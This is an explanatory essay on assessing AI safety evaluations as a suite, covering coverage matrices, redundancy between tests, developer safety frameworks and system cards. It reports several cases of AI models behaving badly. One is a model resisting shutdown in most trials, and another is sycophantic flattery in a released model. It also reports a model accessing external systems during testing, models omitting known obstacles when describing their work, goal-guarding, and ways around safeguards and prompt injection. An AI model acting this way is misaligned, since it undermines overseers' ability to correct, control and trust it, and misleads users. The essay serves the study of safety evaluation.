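# Judging AI safety evaluations as a set: coverage, overlap and gaps

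## What does it mean to judge safety evaluations as a set?

A safety evaluation is any test of an AI model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards that helps people judge whether the model could cause harm. Companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, run many evaluations before a release, and government institutes and independent firms run more. Somebody then has to use all the results together to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. The set of evaluations used for one such decision is a suite.

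Researchers mostly design, score and criticise evaluations one at a time. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 and concluded that the field's main problem is fragmentation rather than scarcity. It is hard to tell which combinations of tests cover distinct risks and which repeat the same measurement, and checking each test separately does not settle this. For example, four excellent tests for hate speech are a poor suite for a model that can also write computer viruses, because none of them measures that ability.

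### What evaluations test

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from virology, where leading language models have surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop laboratory protocols.

A model may have a dangerous ability and hardly ever use it, so other evaluations measure propensity, what the model tends to do when it has a choice. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes one such evaluation, in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models to see whether they would subvert a mechanism for shutting them down. xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 97% of trials.

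Evaluations of safeguards test whether a model's protections, such as its training to refuse harmful requests, still work when someone attacks them. They often fail. Casper and colleagues cite a competition that produced more than 60,000 ways around the protections of 19 AI systems already in use.

All three kinds of evaluation can apply to one risk. For cyberattacks, testers might ask whether a model can break into a computer, whether it does so when nobody told it to, and whether it refuses a criminal who disguises the request. A capable model with strong safeguards and a weak model with none may both give criminals little help, but the capable model could help them much more if somebody removed its safeguards.

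Testers also have several ways of getting an answer. For misuse risks, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods:

- Automated tests, which run at scale without much human supervision. Many of these are benchmarks, meaning evaluations with a fixed set of items and a fixed scoring rule.
- Expert red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker and try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model.
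- Human uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help than without it. Their results depend heavily on who takes part, for how long and on which tasks.

A good score on an ordinary benchmark means a more capable model, which can be less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5 with its much older GPT-2. GPT-5 is better by any technical measure, but someone judging safety might rate it worse because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not.

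### How good tests can form a poor set

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Before the release, it had run its standard evaluation datasets and safety evaluations, asked in-house experts to spend time with the model, and tried it on a small number of users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the evaluation results "generally looked good" and the users in the trial seemed to like the model, though some of the experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Most of these tests may well have measured what their designers intended, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy.

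To find gaps in a set of evaluations before a release, an evaluator can start by listing risks, each of which is called a cell. The evaluator then draws up a coverage matrix, a table with a row for each evaluation and a column for each cell, and marks which evaluations test which risks. A cell with no marks in its column is a blind cell. Coverage is the share of cells that at least one evaluation tests.

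For example, an invented suite has four evaluations, E1 to E4, and a list of six cells. The last cell, undermining oversight, means that a model acts to weaken people's ability to monitor, correct or stop it.

| | Hate speech | Self-harm advice | Privacy leaks | Cyberattack help | Bioweapon help | Undermining oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| E2 | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
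| E3 | | | ✓ | | | |
| E4 | | | | | ✓ | |

Five of the six columns have a mark, so coverage is 5/6, or about 83%. No evaluation covers undermining oversight. However carefully E2 was built, coverage would still be 5/6 without it, because other evaluations already cover the same ground. Dropping any one of E1, E3 or E4 would lower coverage to 4/6. If the developer had spent E2's budget on even a rough test for undermining oversight, the suite would have reached 6/6 with the same number of evaluations.

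Real suites have the same kinds of gap. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study that sorted benchmark questions by the capabilities that concern European regulators, found no questions on whether a model can copy itself, improve itself or do AI research. The whole collection had only five questions on autonomy, the ability to act without human direction. In a matrix that records only yes or no, those five would be enough to mark autonomy as tested.

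A coverage figure depends on what counts as coverage. Li and colleagues compared 40 benchmarks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) against ten risks, and distinguished risks that were a benchmark's primary focus from those it covered partially. Nine of the ten risks are the primary focus of at least one benchmark. Seven benchmarks partially cover the tenth, robustness (whether an agent behaves reliably when, for example, someone rewords its task), but none focuses primarily on it. Coverage is 9/10 if only a primary focus counts and 10/10 if partial coverage counts too.

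The matrix records what evaluations are about. An evaluation is redundant to the extent that one can predict its results from those of the others. Two evaluations that share cells may well be redundant, but the matrix alone cannot prove it. Suppose E1 and E2 cover the same cells, but E1 consists of fixed written questions and E2 of long conversations led by experts. A model could pass E1 and fail E2, in which case E2 would be worth including even though it covers no new cells.

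Evaluations with different labels can also give much the same results. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) compared the scores of 51 models on 12 benchmarks of spatial and robotic reasoning. The two benchmarks that ranked the models most alike are presented as tests of different abilities. One covers spatial relations from a first-person view, and the other covers skills such as judging depth and counting objects.

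### The comparison with an investment portfolio

Solanke writes of "benchmark portfolios", and the comparison with investment is a helpful one up to a point. A sensible investor does not judge a share on its own. Take two shares with the same average return and the same variance σ², a measure of how much the return swings. If the investor puts half the money into each, the variance of the whole is

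σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

where ρ is the correlation between the two returns, which runs from −1 to 1. If the shares always rise and fall together (ρ = 1), buying the second one leaves the risk exactly where it was. If their movements are unrelated (ρ = 0), it cuts the variance in half. The same share is worth more to one investor than to another because of what each already holds.

How much a test adds similarly depends on which tests are already in the suite. In the invented suite, E2 would add two cells if the developer ran it first, but it adds none once E1 is in place. E1 would add three cells to an empty suite but only one, cyberattack help, to a suite that already had E2.

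Navasardyan and Davtyan found the same thing in real scores, though for abilities rather than safety. They built a small suite by repeatedly adding the benchmark that best combined a wide spread of model scores with results that the benchmarks already in the suite could not reproduce. Where2Place, in which a model must point to a spot in an image, had the second-widest spread of the 12 benchmarks. But the benchmark with the widest spread, which they added first, also tests pointing, and they did not add Where2Place until fifth. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), a study of eight safety benchmarks, recommends checking whether a new benchmark measures anything that the suite does not already capture.

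The comparison with a portfolio fails because investors and evaluators want different things. A portfolio's return is the weighted average of the returns on its parts, so a gain on one share offsets a loss on another. A suite of evaluations is meant to find problems, and a good result in one area doesn't offset a bad result in another. Suppose a model responds safely to 99% of the test items on hate speech, 98% on self-harm, 97% on privacy, 95% on cyberattacks and 40% on bioweapons. The average is about 86%, which sounds respectable, but the model's good results on hate speech do not reduce the help it gives someone who wants to make a pathogen. For a release decision, the 40% matters far more than the 86%, especially because a failure on bioweapons could do so much harm.

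Averaging also introduces weights that nobody chose. If the developer averages the four test scores equally, and each test gives its own cells equal weight, hate speech and self-harm advice each make up about 21% of the final figure. Cyberattack help makes up about 8%, only because it shares E1 with two other cells and appears nowhere else. Undermining oversight makes up 0%. Such weights can change how models rank. When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged two pairs of near-duplicate benchmarks before averaging, 22 of the 51 models moved three or more places.

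Another, probably more troubling difference is that investors can see their losses in their accounts, while evaluators get no warning of a blind cell, because it produces no bad score and doesn't change the average. OpenAI learned how sycophantic its model was only after the public had started using it.

### Three questions inside the word "coverage"

The claim "the suite covers 83% of risks" can be mistaken for a fact about the model. It combines three questions that can have quite different answers: whether a risk is on the list, whether anyone tests for it, and whether the test would find the problem.

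A suite's coverage score depends on which risks are on the list. If the developer of the invented suite removes undermining oversight from its list, coverage rises from 5/6 to 5/5 without any new tests. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI obliges developers always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The invented suite tests cyber offence and the biological part of the first category. It has no tests for loss of control, and its own list never included manipulation. The suite therefore covers five of the six risks on its own list but only two of the EU's four, even if the partly tested category counts as covered.

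The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a broader list of risks, including effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. A test of one model before release could hardly capture these effects. It would help if evaluators stated which risks they leave out, but Yu and colleagues found that they did so for only 72 of 210 safety benchmarks.

A developer can know about a risk and still not test for it before release. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work was part of its release process. Anthropic had a similar experience more recently. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the company's testing before release did not anticipate how its models behaved in several serious incidents, and that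 other gaps in its test suite likely remain.

Even where a test exists, it may miss the problem. Suppose E4 consists of direct requests for help with a bioweapon, and the model refuses them all. The cell is marked as covered and the model's score is perfect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get harmful answers from AI models by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, but E4 tests neither method. An evaluation's detection probability for a cell is the chance that it reveals a problem there if one exists. A mark in the matrix does not show this probability. Casper and colleagues state that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

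The tests can still be useful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls the view that safety benchmarks are worthless an overcorrection, and proposes that evaluators report every result alongside the claim it supports. For E4, that claim would be that the model refused this particular set of blunt requests. E4 provides very little evidence about whether the model would help a patient and careful attacker, which is a separate claim.

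## How do AI developers and outside evaluators choose what to test?

Large AI developers make their most important decisions about which risks to test for, and what would count as a bad result, in a safety framework. In this standing document, the company names the catastrophes it worries about and commits to precautions as its models come closer to causing them. The test results appear later in a system card, the report that a developer publishes when it releases a model.

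### From a feared catastrophe to a test

A developer usually names a risk, works out how the harm would come about (a threat model), sets a threshold at which a model's abilities become dangerous, and then picks tests that help determine whether a model has reached it.

Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with older tools, and either instantaneous or irreversible. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The three categories that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, in which models speed up the development of better models.

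Requiring that a risk be measurable is sensible for a company that has to act on results, but it biases the list towards risks that somebody already knows how to test for. OpenAI keeps a second list of "research categories" for risks that do not yet meet the criteria, which includes a model undermining its safeguards. The blind cell in the invented suite, undermining oversight, would probably have started on that list too.

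Each tracked category has up to two thresholds. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI does not release a High model until it considers the risk sufficiently minimised, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

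For the last step, the framework provides for two kinds of evidence. Automated evaluations measure easier-to-test proxies for the dangerous ability, and "deep dives", such as red-teaming by experts, check whether the proxy results are accurate. An internal group of OpenAI leaders then recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

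Anthropic chooses its biology tests to fit its threat model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model released with two levels of safeguards, uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. Anthropic believes that the limiting factor for new weapons is rare expert talent, so a model reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace such experts. A quiz on textbook virology would be a poor test of that ability, so Anthropic runs exercises with human participants and automated tests of difficult design work, such as modelling RNA sequences and predicting whether an altered viral shell will still package its genetic cargo.

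The release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 shows how much judgement is still needed after the tests have been run. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a system card review, quotes the results of an exercise with two scenarios, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model made pervasive errors of judgement, such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work.

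Anthropic concluded that the model remained below CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that outsiders can't tell what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. His complaint seems right. The time saved nearly doubled while the feasibility scores stayed poor, and a threshold phrased as "functionally replacing" an expert doesn't settle which matters more.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version dates from September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" for dangerous capabilities. The company runs early warning evaluations with an alert threshold that a model should reach before it reaches a critical level, which gives the company time to look more closely. Companies that choose tests in much the same way can still cover different risks. Google DeepMind has a critical level for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories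 in 2025.

Developers also change their thresholds. In August 2026 Anthropic revised the ones for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). The same month OpenAI began to rewrite its whole framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) links the decision to GPT-6 Astra, a model that was approaching the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still follow the High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI separates the evaluations it uses to assess a threshold from "additional informational assessments". Unless a coverage matrix records this distinction, a mark in it could stand for either a test that can stop a release or one that only provides information.

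The four steps can also expose a badly chosen test. Suppose the developer of the invented suite sets its threshold at the ability to help a beginner make a known pathogen. E4 can't show whether a model has reached that threshold, because its requests are blunt, and a model that refuses them all gives no evidence of how good its help would have been. The developer would need a version of the model without safeguards and a test of whether its answers work.

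### From thresholds to safety cases

A threshold marks the point at which a developer should worry, but it doesn't show why the model is safe enough once the developer has taken precautions. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power show this with safety cases, structured arguments that break a claim such as "this reactor is acceptably safe" into smaller claims and attach evidence to each.

OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation would be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody planned.

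OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff and release to the public, with a review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, the priority is to contain the model. Tests of alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developer intends, become central before staff use it, and protection against misuse becomes the priority at release. A suite therefore has to test the model earlier, because a test that OpenAI runs a week before public release comes too late to prevent harm that the model could do inside the company.

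Anthropic's *Risk Report* shows more clearly what such an argument looks like in practice. Its section on misalignment rests on eight claims. The third is that there is very unlikely to be severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed, and four further claims support it. One draws on experience with earlier models, another on experiments with adversarially designed training, and a third on the training that these models received. Only the fourth draws on the alignment assessment, which contains most of the evaluations.

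A developer who chooses tests for such an argument will ask which claim a new test would strengthen, which is a better question than whether the topic sounds important. The argument also includes an assumption that a list of thresholds tends to leave unstated. Anthropic's seventh claim is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the list of ways things could go wrong is good enough. No test in the suite can establish this claim, because the tests come from that list. The report devotes about two pages to it, compared with about 12 for the third claim.

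### Tests that start somewhere else

Some of the evaluations in a system card come from the developer's rules about what its model may do. Anthropic, for example, tests how Claude handles requests that touch on the company's usage policy, with separate tests for child safety, self-harm, disordered eating and elections. Like many evaluations in a system card, these did not start from a catastrophe scenario, and they do not need one to justify them.

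Other tests are based on real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on the company's Production Benchmarks, which are conversations modelled on difficult cases from real traffic. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models were not yet answering ideally. It also simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks like those its staff give to its coding agent, Codex, and counted how often a monitor flagged misaligned behaviour. Astra received roughly half as many of the more serious flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

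Developers also create tests in response to incidents. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing in the summer of 2026. The GPT-6 Astra card, published weeks later, includes a honeypot evaluation, in which testers give the model a tempting opportunity to break the rules while it works on hard hacking problems. OpenAI later added an explanation of how this test relates to the model's training and to the incident.

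Testing for the most recent failure makes sense, but a suite that grows this way is always best at detecting failures that have already happened. If the developer also trains the next model to avoid that failure, a pass may show only that the model learned to recognise the situation. OpenAI revised its card to state more clearly which of its alignment evaluations it had built after training.

### What two system cards test

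The table compares the main risks and kinds of test in OpenAI's cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 with those in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a web page, email or other material so that an AI agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's training to refuse.

| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic |
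|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Capability tests for the High and Critical thresholds; outside testing | Exercises with people and automated tests for CB-1 and CB-2 |
| Cyberattacks | Capability tests for the Critical threshold; jailbreak tests | Four named capability tests; internal and external tests of safeguards |
| Faster AI research | Capability tests for the High threshold | Internal measures of acceleration; testing by METR |
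| Misaligned behaviour | Simulated work, honeypots, tests by two outside groups | Automated audit of behaviour, monitoring of staff use, study of the model's internals |
| Prompt injection | Automated attacker; tests with Gray Swan | External red-teaming; tests in coding, computer and browser use |
| Influence operations | Not a tracked category | Simulated campaign, run with a version without safeguards |
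| Harmful conversations | Hard cases based on real use; tests for teenagers | Single requests and long conversations; child safety and mental health |

The two companies agree on most of the rows. They differ more in how they test and in which topics they give a section. Anthropic has sections on political bias and election integrity, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card lacks. OpenAI has six categories of test for users under 18. Both report results on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, but Anthropic puts it under capabilities, while OpenAI gives health its own chapter among the safety results. A count of safety evaluations by chapter would therefore include HealthBench for OpenAI but not for Anthropic.

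The suites also change quickly. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI dropped two prompt injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models had saturated them, scoring too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish one model from another. OpenAI also introduced a new set of alignment evaluations in the card. By 22 September, less than three weeks after publication, it had updated some of them and added Astra's results on the new versions.

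The contents of OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), list MentalHealthBench and a deception test called "Blocker Deception", neither of which the September card listed. "Blocker Deception" appears where the September card had a test called "Coding Deception". By November, OpenAI was reporting that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they described their work, which is useful to know about agents that people give long tasks.

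Anthropic's additions also tend to concern what agents do when unsupervised. In his review of the Fable 5.2 card, Mowshowitz discusses a section on whether the model publishes harmful content to public package registries, where programmers download code. He also covers an evaluation of "goal-guarding", a model's attempts to protect its goals from change in training. Neither topic had its own section in the 5.1 card ten weeks earlier.

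Developers sometimes keep using tests that no longer work well. Anthropic's simulated influence campaign measures how effectively a model can plan and run a covert operation. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported an influence campaign evaluation, which found that model slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. The test could still rank models, but it could not serve its main purpose of showing whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold.

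### How outsiders choose

Outside evaluators usually can't start from a developer's threat model, and most have to compare models from several companies. What they test depends a good deal on whether they publish a ranking or investigate one model in depth.

HELM Safety, which researchers at Stanford University released in 2024, was an early attempt at a common suite. It combines five existing benchmarks to cover six risk categories: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Using existing benchmarks made the suite quick to build and easy for others to check. But it also limited the suite to topics that had interested earlier researchers, and none of the six categories covers cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

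MLCommons, an industry consortium that also runs speed tests for computer chips, first released its AILuminate safety benchmark in December 2024. It began with a list of 12 hazards, from violent crime to bad specialist advice, and commissioned new prompts to cover them. It keeps half of the roughly 24,000 prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. The grades depend partly on a comparison with reference models, so a "good" grade means about as safe as models of a certain date. This is useful to someone buying an ordinary chatbot, but it doesn't establish how much harm is acceptable.

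Gray Swan, which develops automated red-teaming tools, runs a Frontier Hazard Tracker that follows 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas. It also works for the companies whose models it tests. For example, OpenAI used it for the prompt injection tests in the GPT-6 Astra card. Such a firm knows the attacks well but also has a commercial interest in keeping those companies as customers.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, and its mandate determines much of what it tests. When the government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, it announced a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. The institute tests models before release by agreement with developers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card includes sections on the institute's findings about the model's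 alignment and how easily people can monitor it.

METR, a nonprofit research group, keeps to a narrow field. It studies whether models can work autonomously for long periods and whether they can speed up AI research, because its researchers regard these abilities as steps towards a loss of control. This focus proved useful when Mowshowitz reviewed the Fable 5.2 card. METR had recently estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and potentially up to three times. Mowshowitz used the estimate to argue that Anthropic should have declared its threshold for automated AI research crossed.

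For Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic pointed out that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is just short of a doubling, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic, but the range extends to three, which makes the conclusion look fragile. Anthropic currently both chooses the measure and judges the result, and when a result is this close to the threshold, the choice of measure can determine the judgment.

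SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what outside evaluators can find when a developer gives them access. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received several versions of the model. One had its biological classifiers switched off, which are separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. With the classifiers off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading biosecurity screening, while earlier models tested in the same way had refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request on the benchmark.

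Every version with full production safeguards refused throughout, so a tester with ordinary public access would have seen a perfect score. The gap would have mattered only if the classifiers failed, but developers use several safeguards because any one of them might fail. After the repair, going from rarely refusing to always refusing shows improvement on that one benchmark, but testers would need different requests to learn how far the improvement extends.

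### What the law asks for

The European Union's code of practice lists four risks that developers must always assess, and it also sets rules for the quality of the tests. It calls for state-of-the-art evaluations suited to the model and the risk, which must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. With some exceptions, developers must also bring in independent outside evaluators. The code does not prescribe particular benchmarks, which was probably wise because benchmarks quickly stop being useful. Researchers have been left to sort existing benchmarks by the code's categories.

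The code already seems to affect what companies do. Anthropic ran most evaluations of Fable 5.1 itself, but it engages external evaluators under a compliance framework it wrote for the European code and California's frontier AI law. The code may also have prompted Anthropic's influence campaign test, since harmful manipulation is one of the code's four risks. OpenAI's comparable document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the systemic risks defined in European and Californian law. When OpenAI announced it in May 2026, the company stressed that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

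Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in 2028. How much they improve coverage will depend on what auditors may question. Auditors who only confirm that a company followed its own framework could approve a set of evaluations with a serious gap if the framework has the same gap. The audits would be much more useful if auditors could ask why the gap exists.

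OpenAI has announced its support for two California bills, one on independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors. It also proposes to develop voluntary industry standards with other leading developers.

### Has practice changed since the review of 144 datasets?

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 144 openly available datasets for evaluating and improving the safety of language models. Developers used very few of these datasets when they released models, and popular benchmark collections also included very few. The paper describes the choices as "highly idiosyncratic". TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, was a favourite. It is a useful test, but it is only loosely connected to most of the harms in this field.

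System cards in 2026 are much broader. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, including 49 on alignment, and outside groups contribute results that no public dataset could supply. The contents list would do much to reassure anyone who worries that developers barely test for safety.

On the narrower points, though, Röttger and colleagues' finding still largely holds. The safety chapters of the Fable 5.1 card name only a few established public tests, among them the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which was also part of HELM Safety, and MASK, a test of honesty. Most of the other evaluations have generic names or names coined by the developer. OpenAI's card has even fewer familiar names. The two companies do share some tests. Both use ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, but OpenAI uses it in a honeypot to see whether a model will misbehave, while Anthropic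 uses it to measure what a model can do. Both also report external tests of prompt injection.

So the two suites have become large without becoming alike. That is more of a fault if good public datasets were ignored out of habit than if they were left out because every current model passes them. The second reason applied less often when Röttger and colleagues wrote.

### What pushes the choice one way or another

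Expert time is expensive. If all 32 participants in Anthropic's biology exercise worked the full 16 hours, the exercise took 512 hours of skilled work before anyone graded a report. The simulation of 54,000 coding tasks takes computing power but very little human time. Frequent model releases also favour tests that developers can rerun. Between early June and mid-November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published at least seven system cards or updates. On that schedule, if only a slow human study could measure a risk, developers will tend to substitute a quick automated test or not test for it at all.

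Outside evaluators have even less time. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. This was enough time to find and fix a problem, which is impressive, but the schedule rules out whole classes of test, such as a laboratory trial in which beginners try to grow something over several weeks.

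Access also limits outside evaluators. Developers can test versions of a model without safeguards, read its private reasoning, study its internal workings and watch how their own staff use it. An outside group gets only what the developer agrees to provide. Public rankings such as HELM Safety mostly test what any customer can access, so they tend to focus more on what a model will say than on what it could do.

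Developers replace many tests because of saturation, which is when models score close to the maximum. The test that replaced the prompt injection tests OpenAI dropped is also nearly saturated. The rate at which the model resisted indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, so failures fell by a factor of about 18. The rate at which it resisted users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions reached 99.99%. A score near the maximum is reassuring about the kind of attack a safeguard test covers, but on a test of dangerous capabilities it is worrying, or at least not reassuring. A model with a perfect score has at least the ability that the test measures, so the developer can no longer use the test to argue that the model falls below the threshold.

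There's also a case for keeping old safeguard tests that every model passes, because they take few resources to run and catch regressions. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most robust model in September, then in November adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models after seeing regressions in jailbreak resistance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits the company with reporting this plainly.

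Replacing tests makes it harder to compare results over time. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with its latest results, because policies, datasets and graders change. It partly solves this by rerunning recent models on the new tests. But when developers build a test around an old model's failures, the test is biased against that model. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from programs instructed to jailbreak GPT models, and the company says it expects those models to score lower.

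A simple example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that two models each refuse 90% of a large pool of harmful prompts, and that their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the prompts that the first model failed to refuse, the first model scores 0% on them and the second scores 90%, although neither is safer. Real models from the same family have related weaknesses, so the true distortion would be smaller. OpenAI also took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used as a source of training data. This guards against a model that has only memorised its training data, but not against this kind of selection.

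Developers also have a stake in the results. A company that has spent heavily on a model chooses the tests, runs most of them and judges whether the results permit a release. Even without cheating, it can stop looking for problems once the results are good, move an awkward test into the "informational" group, or decide that an alarming score is inconclusive. Anthropic's reading of its influence campaign test may be entirely correct, but it would be better for someone outside the company to make that kind of judgement.

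The record of 2026 suggests that AI companies do not always judge in their own favour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company gathered more evidence and ran extra evaluations before designating GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI then declared that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High for self-improvement. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". All three judgements were damaging or embarrassing to the companies, but all three models still went on sale. There is therefore better evidence that companies will admit to bad results than that bad results will stop them from selling a model.

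### Tailored suites or a common one?

Developers have good reasons for building their own test suites. Anthropic argues that its assessments must change because the risks change as models grow more capable and people use them in new settings. A public test of whether a model can replace a biologist with rare expertise could also give an attacker a list of useful problems, and any public test may end up in a model's training data. Much of what developers test, such as how a model behaves on real tasks inside the company, has no public equivalent.

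Critics reply that tailored suites leave companies unaccountable for their results. A customer or regulator cannot tell from two system cards whether Claude or GPT is safer with teenagers, or easier to turn into a hacking tool, because the companies ran different tests and graded the results themselves. Solanke's complaint about fragmentation supports this objection. A common suite would also make omissions visible, because if ten companies reported on harmful manipulation and one did not, people would ask why.

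The secrecy argument is weaker than it looks, because AILuminate already combines common tests with hidden prompts, and a government institute could keep dangerous biology questions hidden in the same way. The argument from change is stronger. A committee that had to agree on every new test would have struggled to keep up with OpenAI's revisions between September and November. A fixed common suite also gives developers a reason to train for it and neglect everything else.

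For everyday harms such as hate speech or self-harm advice, there seems to be little reason for each company to have its own private benchmark, because models from different companies face similar users and requests. For catastrophic capabilities, the best test depends on a detailed threat model and on what the particular model can do, so requiring one shared benchmark would probably produce neater but worse results.

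A shared benchmark wouldn't have settled the disputes over Anthropic's thresholds. Mowshowitz could see the biology results and still not know what would have counted as crossing CB-2. A developer can keep a tailored suite and meet most of that objection if it publishes, before the tests begin, which results would change its decision, and lets an outsider with full access say whether those results occurred.

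## How is a suite's coverage of known risks mapped?

A researcher can compare two developers' suites, even if they share few tests, by checking both against the same list of risks. This involves choosing a list, deciding whether to label whole benchmarks or single test items, labelling them, deciding how much a partial match counts, and adding up the results. Every step except the last requires judgement, and a small choice in one of those steps can change the final figure more than adding or dropping a test would.

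### Choosing a list of risks

A regulator's list of risks is useful because the developer didn't write it, but legal categories are broad, while a benchmark usually measures something specific. For example, it isn't obvious whether a test of flattery belongs under "loss of control", one of the EU code's four risks. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) addressed this by linking 19 public benchmarks to specific harms, and those harms to the EU's four risks. Readers who disagree with the resulting map can at least find the link they dispute.

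Academic lists of AI risks differ a good deal in what they include. *The AI risk repository* (2024) sorted the risks discussed in earlier documents into seven domains, and the average document covered 67% of the domains. A developer that used one typical document as its list of known risks would miss about two domains before mapping any tests to the list.

The right list also depends on the question. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied how thoroughly companies and outsiders report on a model's effects on society. They rejected some lists as too detailed to apply and others as too general or limited to what models do. The list they chose has seven entries, including carbon emissions and the working conditions of people who prepare and moderate data, and few lists written for catastrophic risks would include either.

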